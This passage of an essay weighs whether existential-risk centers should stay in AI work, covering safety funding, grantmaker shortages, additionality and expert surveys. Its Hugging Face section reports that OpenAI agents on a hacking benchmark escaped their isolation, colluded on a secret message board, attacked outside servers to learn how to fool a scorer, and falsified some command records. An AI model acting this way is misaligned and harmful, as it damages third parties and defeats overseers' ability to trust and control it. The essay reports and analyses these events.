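7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion.

Employees may add a good deal more. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of them take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, and that early hires could have their donations matched three to one.

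The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. That year it gave about $41 million, or 0.025% of its assets, to over 200 organizations. It then approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million of it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing.

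Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's funding concerns the dangers of AI. Its three initial programs include medical research and "AI Resilience", which includes technical work to reduce AI's risks. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants, announced in October 2026, to 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. These grants help the nonprofits explore what AI can do for them, rather than help prevent a catastrophe.

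Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year once both companies were public. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. He presented this as a model projection that depended on both companies going public. The two forecasts only weakly support each other, because both start from what the same two companies might be worth.

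Both forecasts cover giving to all causes. Americans gave $617 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026), so Berger's $40 billion would raise that total by about 6%. The table separates money spent from money promised, and AI safety from everything else.

| Source of money | Amount | Status | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donors, 2017 | about $9 million | spent | AI safety |
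| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | over $400 million | spent | AI safety |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | over $1 billion | planned | AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation, eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | approved, partly paid | several causes |
| Anthropic's fund | $75 billion at the listing value | pledged in shares | no cause fixed |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the offer price | pledged in shares | no cause fixed |
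| Berger's projection | about $40 billion a year | forecast | all causes |
| Ransohoff's estimate | $37–100 billion a year | forecast | all causes |

Any estimate of AI safety's share is a guess. 80,000 Hours thinks the field could receive up to $5 billion a year, as much as it has received in its whole history. That would be about 14% of the money at the low end of Ransohoff's range and 5% at the high end. This is plausible, since hundreds of people at the two companies worry about AI safety. But other causes are strong competitors for the same donors' money. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly supports global health, to $1 billion in July 2026, and charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for the new money.

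Linch's lower threshold for parity with biological risk is $10 billion a year, which is 27% of Ransohoff's lower figure or 10% of the higher one. Such a windfall could make the critic's case much stronger within a few years, but the critic cannot count on this money yet. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

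### How far the money depends on AI share prices

The pledges are in shares, so their value changes with the share price. In late October 2026, before the listing, Lichtenberg valued each Anthropic founder's stake at $14 billion, which made the 80% pledge worth about $78 billion. Less than a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion. On 20 November, the price was back near $83 before closing at $88.91. That rise of almost $6 a share added about $8 billion to the value of the founders' pledge, more than donors had ever given to AI safety, by 80,000 Hours' estimate.

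Share prices can fall as quickly as they rose, and a fall would reduce the wealth of most of the new donors at the same time. Nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's assets are OpenAI shares or rights to them. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the shares' value could change before then. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value.

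Coefficient's current budget is less exposed because Moskovitz first became rich through Facebook, though he and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the two moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

Whether this dependence is dangerous depends on why the shares might fall. If AI progress stalled, the work would become less urgent as funding fell, so the field might not miss the money much. If the shares fell because of a serious accident, a price war or a general financial crisis, funding would shrink even though the danger could be as great as before, or greater. Effective altruists experienced a similar loss in 2022, when the cryptocurrency fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their main backers, collapsed. He was later convicted of fraud. A center that gave up its AI work because others had plenty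 of money would be relying on that money to last, and it might find its former specialists hard to replace.

### Why money may outrun people

Few people decide where donors' money goes in AI safety. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended grants in the field, or 70 to 90 including program leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. Hazell spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion that few people do this work. If donors gave $1 billion a year, each of the 30 to 60 would be responsible for $17–33 million. At $5 billion a year, the field would need 150 to 300 of them to keep the amount per person the same.

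The shortage of grantmakers already leaves money unspent. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient also paused an open call for proposals on AI governance, partly to give its staff more time to look for projects themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

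All three have a reason to stress the shortage. Muehlhauser wants to hire grantmakers, Hazell was urging readers to become grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours was recommending the career. An older comment by Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, only partly supports their account. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back spending, but when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start.

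If good projects go unfunded because too few people are available to review proposals, the next dollar that reaches one of them still does a lot of good, and returns have fallen less than the growth in budgets suggests. If good projects are scarce, the field is already running out of worthwhile things to fund, as the critic would predict. Hazell replies that grantmakers also create projects by approaching possible founders, suggesting research topics and persuading applicants to attempt more, so part of the apparent shortage of projects is really a shortage of people to start them. That is plausible for new organizations but less convincing for research that needs years of training, because a grantmaker cannot produce an experienced researcher in a few months.

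Critics of the centers' focus on AI should count only the work that money has already paid for. If a donor has pledged a billion dollars but not spent it, the money hasn't yet funded any of the research a center might do, so it hasn't made that research less valuable. The pledge does give a center reason to check what donors are likely to fund next before starting a long AI project, especially one that a well-funded nonprofit could finish first.

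## What AI work labs, governments and large funders leave undone

Premise 3 of the critic's argument is that the newcomers do the work the existential-risk centers would have done. Budgets and headcounts are not enough to test this, because a field can double in size while everyone in it works on the same few topics. The relevant measure is the additionality of a center's work, meaning the part of a result that would not have happened without the center.

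### A worked example of additionality

Suppose a center writes a paper on a new way to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and testers will use the method for 24 months before something better replaces it. A frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models) has had the same idea and would have published it a month later. The center has then added one month of use out of 24, or about 4% of the paper's value. If there was an 80% chance that the lab would publish and a 20% chance that nobody ever would, the expected contribution is larger:

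0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.6 months, or about 23%.

With the same staff and time, the center could have written a criticism of the lab's safety testing that no lab would publish. Any effect of the criticism would be due to the center, but that effect might be small. If the criticism has a one-in-ten chance of doing as much good as the testing method, it is worth 2.4 months. That is more than the center gains by publishing the method before a lab that was certain to publish it, but less than it gains when the lab might have dropped the idea.

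These calculations leave out how other people respond. If the center publishes first, the lab's researchers can work on something else, so the duplicated paper is not a complete waste. Feng adds that a project on a little-known topic may attract other donors to that topic, whereas an extra project in a well-funded area is more likely to duplicate other work and less likely to change anyone's plans.

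### Labs and the break-in at Hugging Face

Labs have the models and computing power to study AI's dangers, but they also sell the product, so they have little reason to publish findings that would delay a launch or help a competitor. Other useful work earns no money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of reliable public data on frontier models, which companies often have little commercial incentive to produce. Epoch AI, a research group that started in 2022 and receives money from Coefficient, now supplies some of this data.

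A break-in in July 2026 tested how well a lab can investigate itself. OpenAI was running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

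OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the secret message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, the public had heard of one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

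The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, not to steal the test answers, as press reports had said. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained commands the agents had falsified, all of them apparently small tests.

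OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that it mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on OpenAI's decisions or safety culture. Forlini noticed that it left out the instructions the researchers had given the agents. But some of the story would have come out without the outsiders, because OpenAI had described the message board at a security conference three weeks earlier and its report covered events before and after the period they examined.

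The outsiders had to accept narrow terms. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days on seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement ruled out examining whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

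They took no payment but used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits. The main model was off limits and there was too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Some readers would not call the result independent, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to get access after the next incident. This criticism seems too harsh on the findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI, but it is a fair complaint about the questions nobody could ask.

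The case only partly supports the centers' defenders. Independence mattered a great deal, because outsiders established facts that were not in OpenAI's own report. But those outsiders, METR and Redwood, are AI specialists. A center that employs philosophers, biologists and policy researchers could not have analyzed some 1,300 agent records, many millions of words long. It could contribute more on the terms of access, since someone has to work out when a lab must admit investigators, who chooses and pays them, and what the lab may withhold. Investigators of air crashes and laboratory leaks have faced the same problems.

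Shortly after OpenAI admitted the break-in, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder reported. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had begun a Senate investigation in September. A center would therefore have competitors here too, but only a few, and most of them would not be scholars of other dangerous technologies.

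### Government institutes and their ministers

A government AI institute has nothing to sell, but it must obey the government of the day. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) urged the administration to let the institute publish its research where possible.

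The American institute has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration dropped its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It instead chose Chris Fall, who resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He was the third head to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The institute's staff may still do excellent tests, but the public and other researchers learn little from results that stay inside the government.

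The British institute has been steadier. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it toward national security and crime, as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) records. In his written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle still mentioned that AI could cause harm without a malicious user, so the change did not exclude the loss of human control that worries existential-risk centers. The government has since abolished Kyle's department, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

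The British institute's weakness is that it cannot delay or prevent a model's launch. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member complained that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released a model regardless. The member asked for a law giving the institute power to intervene. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. Parliament has also struggled to question the institute's staff. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

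Officials at a government institute cannot easily campaign for powers that a minister doesn't want, or publish a test result that a minister has told them to withhold. Outside researchers can campaign for those powers, but they can publish the result only if they can repeat the test, which takes engineers and access to the model. A small center would do better to study what powers the institutes need and what they should publish than to try to replace their testing.

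### The limits of large funders

Coefficient Giving argued in October 2025 that other donors could still add a great deal to AI safety. Good Ventures, its main funder, turns down some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. Certain conservative policy groups, for example, may not suit it. A right-of-center policy group also has more influence when it has right-of-center donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give one more.

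Coefficient also admitted that its judgment had sometimes been wrong. It was slow to act on the view that more capable AI had made technical safety research more productive, and a smaller fund supported such work before Coefficient did. Its last reason was that AI safety receives too little money relative to the danger, perhaps a twentieth of what philanthropists give to climate change. For all these reasons, it estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

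Under logarithmic returns, an advantage of that size would offset between one and a little over two doublings of the field's budget. Coefficient was appealing for donors at the time, though, and had chosen these grants as the best available. The comparison is with other AI grants, so it is not evidence that AI work does more good than work on pandemics. It does support the narrower claim that Coefficient does not fund every good AI project, even when it has plenty of money. A center with its own university or foundation money can take on some of the projects that Coefficient leaves unfunded.

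Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had made a bolder version of this case in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). Todd held more than 25 conversations around the end of February 2024, mostly with unnamed senior managers and researchers, and came away thinking that $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as $1 billion added to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient).

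When a reader doubted this, Todd replied with a rough estimate that if the movement has $20 billion to allocate, and more varied opinions improve its decisions by 10%, the variety is worth $2 billion. Todd also thought that concerns about its public image and a shortage of staff kept Open Philanthropy from funding everything worthwhile. The new foundation would be only 5% of Open Philanthropy's size, so for every 20 grants Open Philanthropy made, the new foundation would need to find one that Open Philanthropy had missed and that was twice as good.

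Another reader, Jason, objected that the new foundation would have to do this consistently and at low cost. He added that Open Philanthropy would adjust its plans in response, so the new foundation would pay for many things that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. Similarly, if a center raises money for an AI project that Coefficient was ready to support, its donors mostly save Coefficient money.

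### Neglected topics inside a crowded field

Even a well-funded problem can have solutions that hardly anyone works on. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors and Ace (2023) proposed counting the people and dollars behind a particular solution rather than behind the whole problem. They observed that donors and governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of that amount on preparing to feed people if prevention fails.

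Looking for neglected solutions to a popular problem helps the centers, but the approach is easy to misuse. Linsefors and Ace gave rainforest protection as another neglected solution, and a commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded. Another commenter, who worked in biotechnology, warned that when nobody is pursuing a solution to a popular problem, there may be a good reason. He gave the example of a start-up that has almost no competitors if it counts only firms using its kind of molecule, but many if it counts every firm selling tests for the same purpose. A center could fool itself in the same way by defining its AI topic so narrowly that nobody else appears to study it.

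In replies to the essay, Todd thought that a great solution to a second-tier problem could do more good than an average solution to a top one, but that problems differ in value more than solutions do. Carl Shulman illustrated this with GiveWell's estimates. Giving cash to the world's poorest people does something like 100 times as much direct good as the same spending in a rich country, and malaria nets do over 1,000 times as much. Choosing the problem therefore multiplies the good done by something like 100, and choosing the solution multiplies it by about another 10.

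In the invented example, the other risk had a twofold advantage over AI, which a factor of ten would still easily reverse. But pandemics and nuclear war also have neglected solutions, so a fair comparison is between the best neglected topic in AI and the best one elsewhere.

Todd's interviews in 2024 suggested that the community was somewhat too focused on misalignment (AI with unintended goals) and too little on deliberate misuse or on AI that concentrates power in a few hands. Very little work dealt with problems that would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted, though most of these topics could not yet absorb many people. Todd also mentioned using AI to improve forecasting and decisions, and preparing for very rapid progress, as candidates for more work. In the critic's favor, Todd added that people and money had become better distributed, which made especially neglected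 opportunities harder to find.

### What 59 summit attendees thought in 2026

The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, carried out a more recent survey in February, before the event. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people.

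| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2034 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI is 25% likely (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

Nine people put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 70% or more. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and thought that losing power permanently might not make the future bad. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

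Respondents then rated whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each area, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent dictatorship that rests on AI, averaged highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future good as well as prevent disaster, averaged +0.51.

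Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a very slight lean toward less work. If eight people had each answered one step higher, the average would have been almost zero. But people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward less.

Respondents could name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15% of respondents. In memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. They disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether AI could be trusted to do much of the alignment research.

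One respondent's comment bears directly on premise 3. This person thought national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, so the community should worry more about authoritarian states, a danger more likely to come from those agencies. Labs might also use AI to seize power, and organizations that might do so are poorly placed to guard against it, however much they spend on safety.

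One critic complained that the survey's organizers had invited people who largely shared the views of a few effective altruist institutions, which make up perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The reading list had also featured widely read memos in favor of more work on human takeover, so the survey might have reflected the organizers' own priorities. An organizer accepted the first criticism as fair for an event about existential risk. In response to the second, the organizer said that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data on this.

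Another critic listed groups that such an event might miss, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of those groups were decently represented. An older selection effect is that people who think AGI is far away seldom become leaders in AI safety.

The survey's wording is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget and traded areas off against each other, while others may have voted for growth in almost every area. The survey is therefore decent evidence of which areas one influential group considers neglected, but weak evidence that they actually are.

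Two of its results are more persuasive because they go against the group's habits. The group has long put much of its effort into technical research, but these leaders did not ask for much more of it. They also named concentrated power as a gap two years after Todd's interviewees did. This suggests that the money since 2024 had not closed the gap, although many of the same people may have taken part both times.

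In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), William MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and labor, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power through AI. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, and returns were logarithmic, the next researcher would be 10 to 100 times as valuable working on power concentration as on AI safety.

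MacAskill also polled 16 people at the summit on where to send one highly capable person. They ranked concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and the respondents might not be typical.

It is doubtful that the problem is equally tractable. Hutchinson thought it extremely hard to affect the distant future predictably, and worried that people had moved to the topic partly because others around them had. Chris Leong, commenting on Todd's post, expected most measures against concentrated power to do net harm by spreading dangerous technology to more people than anyone could defend against. Nobody has yet shown that a researcher can reduce this danger at reasonable cost. But working out which measures would backfire is a small research project that needs no computing power.

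### Which gaps suit a small center

The table groups the gaps by what the work requires. The last column is a judgment about centers with between a few and a few dozen people, most of whom are not engineers.

| Gap | Why the newcomers leave it | What it needs | Fit for a small multidisciplinary center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical investigation of AI incidents | Labs dislike outside scrutiny | Engineers, computing power, access to models | Poor |
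| Rules for such investigations | Labs prefer to set their own terms | Law, policy, knowledge of other kinds of accident | Good |
| Public data on frontier models | Companies gain little by producing it | A permanent team of data specialists | Poor |
| Powers and openness of government institutes | Officials cannot easily press their own ministers | Public policy, freedom to criticize | Good |
| AI-enabled concentration of power | Labs and states are possible culprits | Politics, history, law, some technical advice | Good, if useful measures exist |
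| Political and corporate advocacy | Large donors' names can hurt a cause | Campaigners, political contacts | Mixed |

Even the work that suits these centers has drawbacks. As saulius notes, besides doing the groundwork, people who enter a very neglected field usually have no mentors and must persuade supporters to care about a problem new to those supporters, though concentration of power through AI is no longer quite that obscure. The shortage of talent makes one more good researcher valuable, but it also means that a center that hires one may be taking that person from a specialist group. Todd thought in 2024 that the field lacked mentors and managers more than it lacked junior recruits, so a center would add most by employing an experienced scholar who would not otherwise work on AI.

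Journalists, legislators and other university departments can also criticize AI labs independently. An existential-risk center, meanwhile, may depend on donors it ought to examine. The Stanford initiative's $1.5 million, for example, came from Good Ventures, which would make it awkward for the initiative to criticize how Good Ventures spends its money. A center's additionality is what it adds to the work of both the labs and these other critics.

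Premise 3 is therefore mostly true of technical research and model testing, where specialists have more staff, better access and far more computing power, but mostly false of work that examines the labs, governments and donors themselves. A center whose AI researchers write evaluation papers should take the critic's argument seriously, and could answer part of it by moving those researchers to a different AI topic before considering leaving AI.

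## Whether AI risk has grown enough to offset the crowding

Effective altruists who favor work on AI generally accept that the field has grown, but they reject premise 4, which holds that the danger hasn't grown enough to offset that growth. They make three claims: a catastrophe has become more likely, it is nearer, and people can do more to prevent it now that powerful systems exist to study. Each claim affects the value of extra work differently, and the first has the weakest support.

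### What 80,000 Hours and MacAskill recommend

80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics as "nearly tied" at the top of its current list of problems. It concedes that the AI risks are less neglected than they were in 2015 but still considers them badly neglected. McAleese's count of about 1,100 workers may be too low, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important dangers. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy has 3,000–4,000 employees and the World Health Organization over 8,000. The people with the most influence over AI may also not give priority to its worst risks, because AI companies are under pressure to develop products quickly and politicians have elections to win.

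AI safety has a small headcount compared with conservation and public health, but most staff in those fields don't work on catastrophic risks. An existential-risk center is choosing between AI and other catastrophic risks, so the relevant comparison is with the number of people working on those risks. The near tie between AI and engineered pandemics also supports the critic's case, because it means a center whose staff know more biology than computer science should probably choose pandemics.

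In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), for reasons given in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It thought AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was still time to influence it before governments and companies settled on laws and norms. The organization planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It admitted that this would leave other causes more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It called the decision a bet that might fail.

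That October, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) proposed a "third way" for effective altruism. Some people expected the movement to fade away as AI safety took over, and others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill wanted it to help the world through the arrival of AGI, including problems that AI safety groups usually leave out, such as AI-enabled coups, the welfare of AI systems and the governance of outer space. He thought someone working on one of these problems would generally do more good than an additional technical safety researcher. Technical safety had training programs to supply recruits, and some employers offered starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares.

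MacAskill accepts much of the critic's reasoning about crowding but applies it within AI. He acknowledges the main drawback of his plan, which is that the newer areas have few organizations that could employ anyone. He therefore expected most people to pursue other careers at first and switch later. A center that can already offer salaries and offices could let them switch sooner.

### Is a catastrophe more probable?

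AI's weight in the allocation rule has two parts. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody adds any resources, and f the fraction of that chance that a doubling of resources would remove. With total spending A,

value of the next dollar ∝ p × f / A.

Donors' spending on AI safety has risen roughly a hundredfold since 2017. If p doubled in that time and f stayed the same, the next dollar would do 2/100, or 2%, of the good it did then. p would have to rise a hundredfold to offset the growth in spending, which is impossible for anyone who put it above 1% in 2017.

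The starting date matters a lot because most of the growth in funding came before 2022. This table shows how much the next dollar or researcher would be worth if the probability of catastrophe had doubled over each period.

| What grew | Growth | Value of the next unit, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donations, 2017–2026 | about 110-fold | 2% |
| Total funding, 2022–2026 | about 3.3-fold | 60% |
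| Full-time workers, 2022–2025 | about 2.75-fold | 73% |

The second row is rough because it compares Linch's broad estimate for 2022 with one donor's plans. A doubling of the danger would offset a good part of the growth since GPT-4, but almost none of the growth since the centers first started working on AI.

It is also unclear that p has doubled. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for AI with unintended goals, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that none of these risks had changed very much. He said climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in AI had no clear overall direction, because competition between the largest technology companies had made AI more dangerous while new interest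 from governments had made it less so.

The third change that Ord discussed, the move from game-playing systems to language models, had mixed effects. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, which is reassuring. They are also not inherently agents that pursue goals, but that is much less reassuring now that companies run them as agents, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

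Published estimates of AI risk differ from one another far more than any one of them has changed over time. The table gives Ord's estimate and several that 80,000 Hours has collected.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
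| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2,778 AI researchers in a 2023 survey | Human extinction or a comparable disaster | median of at least 5% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction caused by AI within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to find out why people disagree about such risks. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting ordinary events. The experts and superforecasters both thought it about 90% likely that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100, so they mostly disagreed about how dangerous it would be. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', which is equivalent to three doublings of spending under the allocation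 rule. Neither group is an ideal judge, because people who fear AI are more likely to become experts on its risks, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. 80,000 Hours expects that both groups would give higher figures today because AI has advanced so quickly. They probably would, but the superforecasters' figure would have to rise a great deal to reach Ord's.

A center's choice depends on the present level of each risk, so critics and defenders can both overstate the importance of growth in AI risk. Suppose Ord's original estimates are right (1/10 for AI and 1/30 for pandemics), the two risks are equally tractable, and each receives $1 billion a year, which is Linch's rough figure for biological risk. The next dollar would then do three times as much good if spent on AI risk, even if AI had become no more dangerous since 2020. Someone who starts with a much lower estimate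 for AI could favor pandemics instead, even if neither risk had changed.

More recent surveys give alarming figures for lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025. The experts thought that if organizations and governments took no further measures, 18 of the 24 would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. COVID-19, which probably killed more than 20 million people and cost over $10 trillion, passed both thresholds without threatening extinction. These results support treating AI as a global catastrophic risk, but they can't be used to update p for an existential one. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the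 International AI Safety Report 2026 found that expert opinion on loss of control still varied widely.

Baum, one of the most careful skeptics, runs an existential-risk center. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) lists seven characteristics that an AI system might need to take over the world with catastrophic results. Six are abilities: improving its own intelligence, planning against intelligent opponents, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing economic value. The seventh is having goals that would lead to disaster. In simplified form, the risk is the chance that the abilities are enough for a takeover, multiplied by the chance that the goals are dangerous. The models of 2024 fell short on all seven characteristics. Baum advised governments to watch for warning signs and hold off on more aggressive measures until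 some appeared.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like such a sign for hacking and perhaps for planning, since the agents got around their isolation and worked together. It is weaker evidence about goals, because they were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked. In a summary of his research, Baum (2026) still considers an imminent takeover unlikely, but with "some worrying uncertainty". In his 2024 paper, he also noted that people concerned with catastrophic risk could reasonably turn to other things if the risk from AI proved insignificant, which could justify leaving AI whether or not others were working on it.

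### Is it nearer?

The evidence here is much stronger. 80,000 Hours reports that the median estimate of the time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus has fallen from 50 years to five since 2020. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median date of 2033.

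Serious doubts that current approaches would produce AGI count for less after the progress since spring 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up those approaches would produce AGI. Baum was also skeptical that spring, partly because of a theory that language models are "bags of heuristics", or large collections of rules of thumb. Since then, 80,000 Hours reports, Anthropic has built a new product, Cowork, in under two weeks by having its coding agent write most of the program. Coding is a large part of AI research, so agents that are good at it may speed up the development of their successors. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimated that fully automating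 AI research would most likely fit three years of progress into one.

A short deadline matters because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, marginal value depends on all the work people do before they need the solution. A planner in 2017 who expected AGI in 50 years and assumed that donors would go on giving $9 million a year would have expected a total of $450 million. Donors have already given a little under $5 billion, and five more years at $1 billion a year would bring that to about $10 billion. Total work before the deadline would then be 22 times what the planner expected, even though annual spending would be 110 times higher, so the shorter deadline makes up for a fivefold rise in annual spending.

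People who expected AI safety to become a large field may still be surprised by how little time it has left. A second planner, for example, might also have expected AGI in 50 years but correctly foreseen that spending would reach $1 billion a year in 2026, and assumed it would stay there. This planner would have expected total spending of about $46 billion by 2067. If AGI arrives in 2031, the field will have had only $10 billion, and the next dollar is worth over four times as much as the planner thought. Even if donors immediately began giving $5 billion a year, the total would reach only about $30 billion.

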